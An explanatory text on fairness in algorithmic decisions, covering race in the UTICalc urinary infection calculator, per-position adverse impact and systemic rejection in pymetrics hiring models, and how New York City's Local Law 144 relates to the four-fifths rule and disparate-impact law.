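The developers trained version 1 of the calculator on the records of 1,686 children in Pittsburgh and tested it on another 384. According to *Development and Validation of a Calculator for Estimating the Probability* (2018), the calculator recommended 8.1% fewer urine tests than the American Academy of Pediatrics' algorithm and missed no infections, while the algorithm missed three. Version 2, from 2020, kept race but alerted doctors when race alone had changed the recommendation to a test. In 2021 the American Academy of Pediatrics retired its urinary tract infection guideline because of "improper use of race as a factor in disease risk".

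Race was associated with UTI risk. *Reassessment of the Role of Race in Calculating the Risk* (2022), the review behind version 3, pooled 11 studies and found that the odds of a UTI were 2.44 times as high in non-Black children as in Black children, and 4.84 times as high in the studies with the least risk of bias. The reviewers replaced race anyway, and the new model was about as accurate overall.

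Suppose non-Black children with certain symptoms have a 3% risk. With an odds ratio of 2.44, Black children with the same symptoms have a risk of about 1.25%. A model that uses race recommends a catheter only for the non-Black children and misses every infection among the Black children. If a quarter of the children are Black, as in the training data, a race-blind model estimates a risk of about 2.5% for every child and recommends a catheter for all of them. The true positive rates become equal, but doctors must catheterize 80 Black children to find one infection, compared with 33 non-Black children. The heart attack clinic faced the same choice when it applied one treatment threshold to groups with different risks.

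### The change in recommendations

Anderson and colleagues compared versions 1 and 3 on the original test data. After they excluded incomplete records, 112 Black children and 180 other children remained. At the first stage, the equal opportunity difference (the gap in true positive rates) fell from 0.44 to 0.14, a drop they report as highly significant (p < 0.0001).

| Change from version 1 to version 3 | Black children | Other children |
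|---|---|---|
| No catheter to catheter | 27 | 8 |
| Catheter to no catheter | 7 | 35 |
| No change | 78 | 137 |

About a quarter of all recommendations changed. The share recommended for a catheter rose by 18 percentage points among Black children and fell by 15 points among other children. These shifts nearly canceled out, so the overall rate only fell from 58.6% to 56.2%.

### Expected utility

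To estimate what these changes meant for patients, Anderson and colleagues built a decision tree. It starts with two decisions, whether to catheterize and whether to give antibiotics. It then branches according to whether the urine test is positive, whether the child has a UTI and whether the infection resists the antibiotic, which they assumed happens 10% of the time. Since a doctor doesn't know the result of the urine test when deciding on a catheter, they estimated it with a neural network trained on earlier patients. Each path through the tree ends in an outcome with a utility, a number for how good that outcome is. The expected utility of a decision is the average over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

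expected utility = sum of P(outcome given decision) × utility(outcome)

They based the utilities on what a patient or insurer would pay. An emergency visit costs $900 without a catheter and $1,300 with one. Inserting the catheter costs $23.67, and antibiotics cost about $4. A child whose infection persists comes back for another $900 visit and a course of antibiotics.

| Outcome | Total cost |
|---|---|
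| No catheter, no UTI | $900 |
| No catheter, missed UTI | $1,804 |
| Catheter, no UTI, no antibiotics | $1,324 |
| Catheter, missed UTI | $2,228 |
| Catheter and antibiotics, no UTI or successful treatment | $1,328 |
| Catheter and antibiotics, resistant UTI | $2,232 |

To turn costs into utilities, they subtracted a constant from each cost, squared the result, rescaled it to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted it from 1. They chose a constant of $1,117.50 because it gave using a catheter and not using one equal utility in the tree at a risk of 2%, in line with UTICalc's threshold.

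Expected utility parity is the difference between the groups' average expected utilities, here the figure for other children minus the figure for Black children.

| | Version 1 | Version 3 | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, all children | 0.9504 | 0.9499 | −0.0005 | 0.54 |
| Expected utility parity | −0.0151 | −0.0068 | +0.0083 | 0.44 |

Neither change was statistically significant, so Anderson and colleagues concluded that the large improvement in equal opportunity had not made outcomes better or fairer.

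The negative sign means that Black children had higher expected utility under both versions, but version 3 halved their advantage. Given the group sizes, the figures imply that average expected utility fell by about 0.006 for Black children and rose by about 0.003 for the others. The overall average barely moved because these changes offset each other, as the changes in catheterization did.

### Did outcomes stay the same?

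A non-significant result in 292 children can't show that nothing changed. Under the values above, treating one UTI instead of missing it raises that child's utility by about 0.26, and so raises the average across all 292 children by 0.0009. The reported change in expected utility is smaller than that increase in the average.

The reported margins of error also undermine the contrast between the two metrics. The utility gap narrowed by 0.0083, about three times the reported standard deviation of 0.0027, which would normally be significant, yet the p-value is 0.44. The equal opportunity difference shrank by 0.297, only twice its standard deviation of 0.149, yet its p-value is below 0.0001. Anderson and colleagues calculated these figures from repeated random samples of 100 children. Each sample would contain about 38 Black children, and only those with a UTI would count toward the true positive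 rate.

A bigger problem is that the expected utilities are calculated from each version's own predictions instead of the infections doctors found. Suppose version 1 predicts a 1% risk for a child, but the true risk for similar children is 3%. The tree then counts only a third of the expected harm from not testing. A model that understates a group's risk can therefore appear to produce better outcomes for that group. Anderson and colleagues recalibrated the predictions and again found almost no change in average utility (−0.0004), but recalibration solves the problem only if it makes the predictions accurate within each group.

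Medical bills are also a poor measure of harm because they leave out the child's pain and any lasting kidney damage, the two harms that make the decision difficult. The formula gives a slightly higher utility to a healthy child who gets a catheter than to one who does not, because $1,324 is closer to $1,117.50 than $900 is. Setting the constant to match the 2% threshold reflects some of the clinical judgment behind that threshold, but it can't correct the ranking of individual outcomes.

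The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of race, because version 3 added two predictors when it dropped race. Its second stage also detects a smaller share of infections than version 1's. The equal opportunity figures cover only the first stage, but the decision tree uses both, so a worse second stage could cancel some of the benefit of a better first one. Anderson and colleagues mention earlier analyses in which removing race did narrow the gap in true positive rates, with a negligible effect on the number of UTIs diagnosed.

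Counting missed infections leads to a different conclusion. In *External Validation of the UTICalc with and Without Race*, Smith, Kshetrapal and colleagues (2023) applied both versions to 185 children with a confirmed UTI and 197 without one.

| Missed infections | Version 1 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Black children | 10 | 2 |
| Other children | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 6 |

If these results hold elsewhere, version 3 would spare some Black children a delayed diagnosis. But the numbers are small and come from one hospital. The researchers also included only children who had both a urinalysis and a urine culture, so the sample leaves out children whom doctors decided not to test.

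The developers, however, expected "an 18% increase in testing of Black children" without finding more UTIs, according to Clay Smith's summary of the 2022 review. One reader objected that Black children would undergo more invasive procedures and get more unnecessary antibiotics for no benefit. Smith took the objection seriously and called for research on whether overtesting occurs.

### How much accuracy a race-blind model loses

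UTICalc is part of a broader move away from race-based tools in American medicine, which KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes in a growing number of specialties and institutions. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (2025), Coots, Saghafian and colleagues measured what patients might lose as a result. They made race-blind versions of three established risk models by averaging each model's predictions across racial groups. The table gives net benefit, which weighs correct flags against false ones, per 10,000 people.

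| | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Statins | Preventive drugs | CT scan |
| Risk threshold | 7.5% | 1.67% | 2% |
| Same recommendation from both versions | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Net benefit, race-blind version | 388 | 11 | 158 |
| Additional net benefit from using race | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.76 |

The race-blind versions were badly calibrated. For example, they underestimated Black people's risk of heart disease and lung cancer. Yet using race added little net benefit. Few people were close enough to the threshold for their recommendation to change, and those who were had little to gain or lose, since treatment is only just worthwhile at the threshold.

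Coots and colleagues had found the same pattern in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023). When a model based on age and body mass index gave Asian patients a 1% risk of diabetes, about 2% had it, which is above the 1.5% threshold for screening. Adding income, family history and other information did not remove the error. But assuming a screening costs $100, adding race to the model was worth only about $1.50 per person on average, and almost $8 per Asian person.

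This argument is weaker when treatment is scarce. If only people with a risk above 12% could get statins, many who missed out would be well above the 7.5% at which statins become worthwhile. Using race would then increase net benefit for Black patients by about 80 per 10,000, from 533 with the race-blind model. A race-blind model is therefore a greater concern for programs with limited places, such as care management, than for statin prescriptions.

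The argument also fits UTICalc less well than it fits these three models. Catheters aren't scarce, but a quarter of UTICalc's recommendations changed, compared with at most 5% in the table. UTICalc's developers added new predictors to make up for the lost information about race, whereas the averaged models had no such replacements.

### Should a clinical model use race?

The argument for using race is that it makes risk estimates more accurate, which benefits patients. In *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani argue that this holds for patients of every race, and that race should be treated like any other predictor. Manski adds in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) that doctors don't need to know why risk differs between groups to use the difference. Including race can also compensate for incomplete records.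 The Association of Health Care Journalists' *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity* describes research by Zink and colleagues on family history. If hospitals record family history less completely for Black patients, a blank entry is weaker evidence of low risk for a Black patient than for a white one, and a race-blind model can't account for that difference.

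Opponents answer that "race is not the same as every other covariate", in a passage quoted in *What is the general Welfare?* (2025). Race is a social category, and doctors have no clear rule for classifying, say, a child with one Black parent. Using race can encourage the belief that racial differences in health are biological, and can reduce patients' trust. The Markup also reports, in *Is the patient Black?* (2025), that a race-based calculation of kidney function delayed Black patients' access to transplants for years. If the gain in net benefit is as small as Coots and colleagues found, avoiding these harms could easily outweigh it. Even so, Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026) warn in *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence* that removing race is not enough when the remaining data reflect past bias.

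Both sides need to know whether the recorded difference in risk is real. If doctors miss more infections in Black children, a model that uses race and is trained on their records will underestimate those children's risk. The evidence suggests that missed infections do not explain the whole difference in UTI rates. *Racial differences in urine testing of febrile young children* found that Black children were less likely to get a urine test, but that 2.4% of those tested had a UTI, compared with 3.3% of white children tested. If doctors had been testing only the most obvious cases among Black children, the rate among those tested should have been higher. The lower testing rate was also not associated with more missed diagnoses.

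The strongest case for version 1 is therefore that it spares Black children catheterizations they are less likely to need. The strongest case for version 3 is that a Black child with a UTI is less likely to go untreated, with little or no loss of overall accuracy. Which matters more depends on how bad a catheterization is compared with a delayed diagnosis, which the utilities in the decision tree don't measure.

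UTICalc now leaves part of that judgment to families. Since 2023 it has recommended a urine test when the risk of infection is above 5%, advised against one when it is below 2%, and encouraged doctors and parents to decide together in between, according to *Diagnosing Urinary Tract Infection in Young Febrile Children in the Emergency Department* (Kinlin, Gravel and colleagues, 2026). The study tested version 3 on 2,561 children at two Canadian hospitals. With a 2% threshold, the calculator would have missed four of 111 infections and required 1,719 urine tests. The doctors there, who mostly relied on their own judgment, missed two and ordered 1,157 tests. With a 5% threshold, the calculator would have required only 731 tests but missed 20 infections.

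In the earlier example, the race-blind estimate of 2.5% falls in the range where parents help decide. If the pooled odds ratio is right, that estimate is twice the true risk for the Black children and slightly too low for the others.

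## The pymetrics hiring tests that passed in aggregate and failed by position

The hiring-software company pymetrics screens job applicants by how they play online games. It tested its models against the four-fifths rule, which calls for an impact ratio of at least 0.8. Outside auditors found the testing sound, and the company's own researchers found that no racial group of real applicants fell below 0.8 in aggregate. In 2026, independent researchers applied the same metric to the company's recommendations one position at a time and found adverse impact against Black applicants in about one position in ten.

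### From games to a recommendation

To build a model for a role, pymetrics asked at least 50 of the employer's successful employees in that role to play its games. The 12 core games come from psychology experiments and have no winning score. One involves popping balloons, for example, and is meant to measure tolerance for risk. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), describe how the company turned the results into a model:

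1. It converted each person's play into a set of features, 64 in the code they examined.
2. It compared the employees with an "out group", players from its database chosen to resemble likely applicants.
3. It trained a support vector machine, a kind of classifier, to tell the two sets of people apart.
4. Applicants played the same games, and the model scored how closely their play resembled that of the employees.

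Applicants with scores below the 50th percentile were usually "not recommended". Those from the 50th to the 70th were "recommended", and those above the 70th "highly recommended", although employers could choose other cutoffs.

The label, being a successful current employee, is a proxy for being able to do the job, much as cost was a proxy for illness in the care-management algorithm. If most of an employer's staff in a role belong to one racial group, the model may favor styles of play more common in that group, even though race is not an input. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers behind the 2026 analysis, says she suspects something like this happened but that they have no causal evidence.

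### Testing a model before release

The company first built its toolkit, audit-AI, for its own use, according to VentureBeat's *Pymetrics open sources Audit AI, an algorithm bias detection tool*. The toolkit divides the lowest group pass rate by the highest. The result, called the "bias ratio", equals the lowest impact ratio of any group. In an example from the documentation, pymetrics' *audit-AI*, each group has 1,000 users, and a model passes 250 Asian, 270 Black, 240 Hispanic and 260 white users. The bias ratio is 24% ÷ 27%, or 0.89, so the model passes. The toolkit also runs several statistical tests to check whether a difference could be due to chance.

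audit-AI detects bias but leaves its removal to the developer. pymetrics (2023) says that it proactively debiases each of its algorithms. In practice, its data scientists searched for a set of game features that produced both accurate predictions and a bias ratio above 0.8. If they found none, they could ask the employer to reconsider which employees to use as examples, or release no model at all.

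Pymetrics calculated the ratio on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 earlier players who had reported their race and sex, chosen so that each racial and gender category was equally represented. It tested each finished model at both the 50th and the 70th percentile, because the ratio depends on the cutoff. Suppose two groups have bell-shaped scores and one group's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower. At a cutoff that half of the higher-scoring group passes, 42% of the other group passes, a ratio of 0.84. At a cutoff that 30% of the higher-scoring group passes, 23% of the other group passes, a ratio of 0.78. The model therefore meets the four-fifths rule only at the lower cutoff.

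### The 2021 audit

Wilson and three other computer scientists at Northeastern University audited this process in the summer of 2020. pymetrics provided the computing power and funded the audit through a grant to the university, which it paid in full before the auditors delivered their findings. The contract let the auditors publish unfavorable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problems. Four pymetrics employees are coauthors of the published account, but it states that they did not alter the methods or results.

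The auditors received the code and recorded results for seven completed models. pymetrics had picked five at random from recent projects and a sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the adverse impact tests. Only the seventh came with its underlying data, so the auditors focused on it.

Wilson and colleagues asked five questions:

- **Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly?** It did, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic categories.
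- **Do the models use race or sex as a feature?** They did not.
- **Could a client get a biased model released by supplying manipulated employee data?** The auditors tried and failed. The tests either caught the bias or led the search to a model that passed.
- **Could a careless or malicious data scientist release a biased model?** The software did not prevent it. The company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable.
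- **Could the handling of missing data make the tests misleading?** Players from different groups left different amounts of data missing. The auditors filled the gaps in several other ways, and the model still passed at cutoffs up to the 80th percentile.

The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed. But they had agreed in advance not to question the company's choice of the four-fifths rule or its demographic categories, and not to test combinations such as Black women. They also did not examine the company's checks on models already in use, or whether the games measure anything that matters for job performance. They warned that the bias group might not resemble the people who apply for a particular job.

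The audit is therefore good evidence that the company did what it said it did before release, but it offers little evidence about what happened to applicants afterward. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, which examined early audits of hiring algorithms, argues that auditing will not produce accountability on its own.

### The company's results on real applicants

Researchers at pymetrics later published results for about 400,000 applicants to 60 jobs at 26 employers. On average, Black applicants were selected at 0.93 times the rate of white applicants, Hispanic applicants at 0.97 times the rate of white applicants, and women at 0.98 times the rate of men. The researchers argued that these figures should be compared with those of conventional hiring tests, which often have much larger racial gaps. That is reasonable for an employer choosing between tests, but individual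 models can still be unacceptable even when the average is better than that of other tests.

The company's own figures are consistent with failures at individual jobs. Across the 52 jobs in the comparison between Black and white applicants, the ratio had a standard deviation of 0.10, which put the four-fifths threshold only 1.3 standard deviations below the average. If the ratios were roughly normally distributed, about one job in ten would have fallen below 0.8.

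### How pooling hides adverse impact

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained much more of the company's data under an agreement that gave it no veto over their research. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The researchers counted any score above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, the models recommended 58% of a position's applicants.

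When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, they got the same result as the company. The selection rate was 58.3% for white applicants, 56.8% for Hispanic applicants, 53.3% for Asian applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants. Dividing the lowest rate by the highest gives an impact ratio of 0.90. The researchers object that US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job, since the rule is meant to identify discrimination by a particular employer.

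Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) illustrates the problem with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants apply for each job:

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio of the less selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 80 | 60 | 0.75 (white) |
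| Finance job | 40 | 60 | 0.67 (Black) |
| Both jobs pooled | 120 | 120 | 1.00 |

The tool fails the four-fifths rule for each job, in opposite directions, but the pooled ratio is 1.0. A Black applicant turned down for the finance job doesn't benefit when the tool recommends someone else for the warehouse job.

audit-AI has a feature that seems designed for such cases, the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, which looks for differences across regions or over time. It compares groups within each region or period and then combines the results. If an auditor applied it to the two jobs, it would find nothing. If race made no difference to selection, about 70 Black applicants would get the warehouse job and 50 the finance job. The actual numbers are 10 higher and 10 lower, and the test adds these differences together to get zero.

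### Separating real gaps from chance

An impact ratio below 0.8 can easily arise by chance when few people apply. Bommasani and colleagues therefore counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the gap was also statistically significant. They used a z-test:

z = (rate₁ − rate₂) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here rate₁ and rate₂ are the selection rates of the most selected group and the group of interest, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the two groups' combined selection rate. A z of at least 1.96 counts as significant. In the finance job, p is 0.5, so z is 0.20 ÷ √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02), or 2.8. If only 10 people from each group had applied and the selection rates were unchanged, the ratio would still be 0.67, but z would be only 0.9.

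Testing hundreds of positions creates another problem. Even if the models treated both groups alike, z would reach 1.96 in a given direction about once in 40 comparisons, or about 19 times in 772 positions. To allow for this, the researchers used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It ranks the p-values of all the tests from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises with its rank:

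limit for the k-th smallest p-value = 0.05 × k ÷ number of tests

The largest p-value within its limit counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones. The correction is meant to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions flagged. It is imperfect here because the comparison group is whichever group had the highest selection rate, and that rate may be partly due to chance.

### Results for each position

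The table gives the results for positions with enough data on race. The last two rows use the corrected results.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Adverse impact, before correction | 75 (8.5%) | 136 (17.6%) | 46 (6.1%) | 17 (1.9%) |
| Adverse impact, after correction | 47 (5.3%) | 82 (10.6%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
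| Share of the group's applications that went to these positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 18.5% | 30.7% | 2.0% | 1.1% |

Press coverage has sometimes confused the last two rows. Even Stanford HAI writes that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions with adverse impact against them, but 26% is the share of their applications that went to such positions.

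The 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received about 40,000 applications from them, or roughly 490 each. That is more than twice the average, partly because a gap in selection rates is easier to confirm when more people apply. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions as often as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have succeeded, or 29 in every 100. For Asian applicants, the figure is 29,320, or 25 in every 100.

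Cancellation, as in the warehouse and finance example, probably explains only a small part of the difference between the pooled and separate results, because very few positions showed adverse impact against white applicants. It is more likely that positions without adverse impact diluted the results from positions with it. If 90 positions of equal size had an impact ratio of 0.92 and ten had a ratio of 0.70, with the same white selection rate throughout, the pooled ratio would be about 0.90, which matches the actual pooled ratio for Black applicants.

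Averaging the ratios by occupation also hides most of the failures. In computer and mathematical jobs, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, but 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact. The average fell below 0.8 only for Black and Asian applicants in architecture and engineering, where few positions had enough data.

The researchers found much less adverse impact by sex, with women affected in 1.75% of positions and men in only one. But 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against them, and the 2021 audit had not tested Black women as a separate group. This figure is not directly comparable with the 25.9% for all Black applicants, because splitting groups by sex tends to raise the highest selection rate, against which the others are measured.

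Another hiring tool shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. *Gender equity in hiring* examined 208 models based on personality tests. In the 124 models that selected women at the same rate as men or a lower one, the average impact ratio was 0.91, but eight were below 0.8. In the 84 that favored women, the average was 0.90, and three were below 0.8.

### Why passing before release is not enough

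pymetrics tested its models on the bias group, but employers used them on whoever applied. A model can treat two groups equally in one set of people and unequally in another. Suppose a model recommends 70% of people who play cautiously and 30% of everyone else. In the bias group, half of the Black players and half of the white players are cautious, so the model recommends 50% of each and the impact ratio is 1.0. Among the applicants for a particular job, 60% of white people and 30% of Black people happen to be cautious. The model now recommends 54% of the white applicants and 42% of the Black applicants, a ratio of 0.78. Nothing about the model has changed.

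Such differences are likely, because people choose where to apply. A job's location, its pay and the employer's reputation can all attract different kinds of people from different groups. pymetrics matched the bias group to each project by language, by whether people played on a phone or a computer, and occasionally by region. This matching would not reproduce the applicants for a specific job.

Bommasani and colleagues analyzed data on 555 models used for 1,746 positions, an average of about three positions per model. Each position attracted its own applicants, so a single test before release could not show how a model would perform for every position.

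The margin for error was also small. The company looked for the most accurate model that satisfied the four-fifths rule, so it could release one with a ratio of 0.81 on the bias group. A modest difference between that group and the applicants could push the ratio below 0.8. A stricter limit before release, such as 0.9, would protect better against this, though it might make the model less accurate.

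The company told the 2021 auditors that it retested models on real applicants and replaced any model that failed. Retesting can catch problems that a bias group misses, but only after a model has screened people. It also has to be done separately for each position, because the pooled ratio may look fine even when some positions fail.

### Rejection from every position

Even separate tests for each position cannot show whether the same people are rejected repeatedly. Suppose two employers each reject 40 of the same 100 applicants. About 16 people will be rejected by both if the employers' decisions are independent, but all 40 will be if they use the same model. Each employer's selection rate and impact ratios can be the same in both cases.

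Bommasani and colleagues call rejection from every position a person applies to "systemic rejection". Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If every position had independently rejected the average 42% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. The researchers used a more exact baseline, which also assumes independent decisions but uses each position's own rejection rate. Systemic rejection was significantly more common than this baseline for every number of applications.

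Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected from all of them. This figure has attracted attention, but it represents only about 20 people. The result for four applications is more reliable because it represents about 3,600.

Some repeated rejections were automatic because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days and used 42 of its models for more than one employer. An applicant assessed twice by the same model in that period would get the same score. But few people applied to different employers that used the same model, so most of the excess repeated rejections must have come from different models that scored the same results similarly.

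Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, rejection from every position was about as common as independent decisions would predict. However, Kline and colleagues had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in how well they suit the jobs. Some would be rejected repeatedly even if every employer used a different method, so the comparison probably overstates how much of the repeated rejection comes from sharing a vendor. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the people rejected everywhere would have done well, because they had no measure of applicants' quality.

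The researchers also ran the games of 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models. Every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 models, so nobody was unsuitable for every job by the company's own standard. Because people don't apply for every job, the researchers repeated the exercise with only the models that had screened each applicant, plus others that had screened some of the same people. An applicant would need to apply to 25 positions to reduce the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. But 84% of applicants applied to only one position that pymetrics screened.

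### Limits of the evidence

About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, partly because some employers did not let pymetrics ask. Bommasani and colleagues could not count these applicants and had to exclude positions with too little data, so they expect that they missed some adverse impact. They probably did undercount the people affected. But the share of positions they found to have adverse impact could be too high or too low, because the excluded positions may differ from the rest and people who report their race may differ from those who don't.

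The 0.5 cutoff is another simplification, because some employers used the "highly recommended" category or divided applicants into five tiers, and the impact ratio can change with the cutoff. The researchers also do not know how hiring managers used the recommendations. They assume that applicants who were not recommended were very likely to be rejected, which is plausible when a position attracts 2,404 applications on average.

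Only a little over half of the employers were based in North America, and many applicants lived elsewhere, so US employment guidelines may not apply to some of the positions. The results also may not describe the current models, because the data are several years old and the assessment company Harver acquired pymetrics in August 2022, a few months before the records end. Harver did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

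None of this research tested whether the games predict how well people do their jobs. The company's researchers checked whether a model trained on 80% of an employer's successful employees could recognize the other 20%. This shows that the model can identify people who resemble those employees, but not that the applicants it rejects would perform worse. Wilson and colleagues saw a confidential presentation of other validation studies and urged the company to publish the results.

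Without a record of job performance, nobody can check the models for equal opportunity either. An employer could start building one by letting a random sample of applicants through the first stage regardless of their scores, as Bana suggests in her interview with Smith, and then seeing how they do.

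## New York City's bias-audit law and the four-fifths rule

Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required New York City employers that screen applicants with software to publish impact ratios like the pooled ones that made pymetrics' models look fair. The ratios are calculated as in the 1978 federal guidelines, which are also the source of the four-fifths rule. But the law omits the guidelines' 0.8 threshold and their requirement for evidence that a test relates to the job, so a published ratio can show a disparity without establishing whether the tool is legal.

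### What employers must publish

Local Law 144 forbids an employer to use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor calculates each group's selection rate if the tool selects applicants or sorts them into classes. If the tool scores applicants, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

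The auditor then uses whichever rate applies to calculate impact ratios for men and women, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of the two. The audit does not cover age or disability. The employer must post the ratios and rates on its website, along with the number of applicants in each group and the number whose sex or race is unknown.

The rule gives the example of an employer that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". These are five of the 14 combined groups:

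| Group | Applicants | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic men | 16 | 75% | 1.00 |
| Pacific Islander men | 4 | 75% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 20 | 50% | 0.67 |
| White men | 20 | 35% | 0.47 |
| Asian women | 12 | 25% | 0.33 |

The rule sets no pass mark, so this employer can publish the 0.33 and keep using the tool. The employer also doesn't have to show that people who score well on "culture fit" do the job better.

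Small groups can distort the results. If the fourth Pacific Islander man had also scored above the median, that group's rate would have been 100%, and the ratio for white men would have dropped from 0.47 to 0.35 with no change in their own scores. An auditor may leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but this group was too large to exclude, with four people out of 168 (2.4%).

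In larger samples, the exclusion can remove a warning. The rule's other example has 2,571 applicants, and the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.79, for 17 Native American women. An auditor could exclude this group, but the employer would still have to publish the number of applicants in it, their selection rate and the auditor's reason. The exclusion would be defensible because selecting one more of these women would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

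The scoring rate measures the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer may interview only the top tenth of candidates. As in the pymetrics example, a tool's impact ratio can be above 0.8 at the median and below 0.8 at a stricter cutoff.

Auditors can also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The rule does not require separate results for each employer or position, so combined results can hide adverse impact in individual positions, as they did in the pymetrics data. If there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data but must explain where it came from.

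Auditors also have a lot of discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law lets them leave out certain periods of historical data if they disclose the omission, and that they decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose company sells software for these audits, list data reliability and the range of groups covered among the areas that need attention.

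### The 1978 guidelines

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Departments of Labor and Justice, and the Civil Service Commission adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. Under the guidelines, these federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, and generally do not if it is above four-fifths.

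The word "generally" allows for exceptions in both directions, which the guidelines go on to list. A gap that passes the four-fifths test can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's actions discouraged one group from applying. A gap that fails the test may not count if it is based on small numbers.

The first exception matters most for software that screens very large numbers of people. Suppose a tool advances 8,000 of 100,000 white applicants and 7,600 of 100,000 Black applicants. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.95, but the z-test described in the pymetrics case gives 3.3, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Courts have often treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as suspect. The employer could argue that a difference of 0.4 percentage points has no practical importance, though Black applicants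 could respond that 400 more of them would have advanced at the white selection rate.

When a selection procedure has an adverse impact, the employer must validate it and keep the documentation, according to HRCI's *Regulatory Agendas Released* (2026). Validation means gathering evidence that the procedure is related to the job, for example that people with higher scores later perform better. New York's law requires the same calculation but not validation.

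### From a disparity to a violation

The legal doctrine is older than the guidelines. Duke Power, a North Carolina utility, required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for all but its lowest-paid jobs. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids requirements that exclude Black applicants and are unrelated to job performance, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. This is known as disparate impact. Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, in three steps:

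1. The applicants show that a particular employment practice causes a disparity by race, color, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet its needs and that it refuses to adopt it.

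Suppose a model shortlists 30% of white applicants and 21% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. The employer shows that the model's scores predict job performance. The Black applicants then present another model that predicts performance equally well and shortlists 30% of white applicants and 27% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The employer loses the case if it refuses to switch. But a model with a ratio of 0.90 could still be unlawful if the gap is statistically significant and its scores don't predict job performance.

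Bias-detection toolkits can help with the first step by measuring a disparity, and with the third by finding similarly accurate models with smaller gaps. They can help with the second only if the label measures job performance, which the label in the pymetrics models did not.

The Supreme Court also rejected one use of aggregate figures in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut required state employees who wanted promotion to supervisor to pass a written test, which 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Court held that these promotion rates were no defense against a claim by the Black candidates whom the test had eliminated, because the law protects individuals and promoting one Black employee does not remedy discrimination against another. The same reasoning counts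 against an employer that defends a screening tool with its overall hiring figures.

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) argue in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that computer scientists have mistaken one part of this process for the whole. Researchers turned the four-fifths rule into a "disparate impact" metric, which then spread through toolkits to fields the guidelines never covered. They say the metric gives the 0.8 threshold a moral force the original rule lacked, because a model seems wrong if its ratio is below the threshold and acceptable if it is above.

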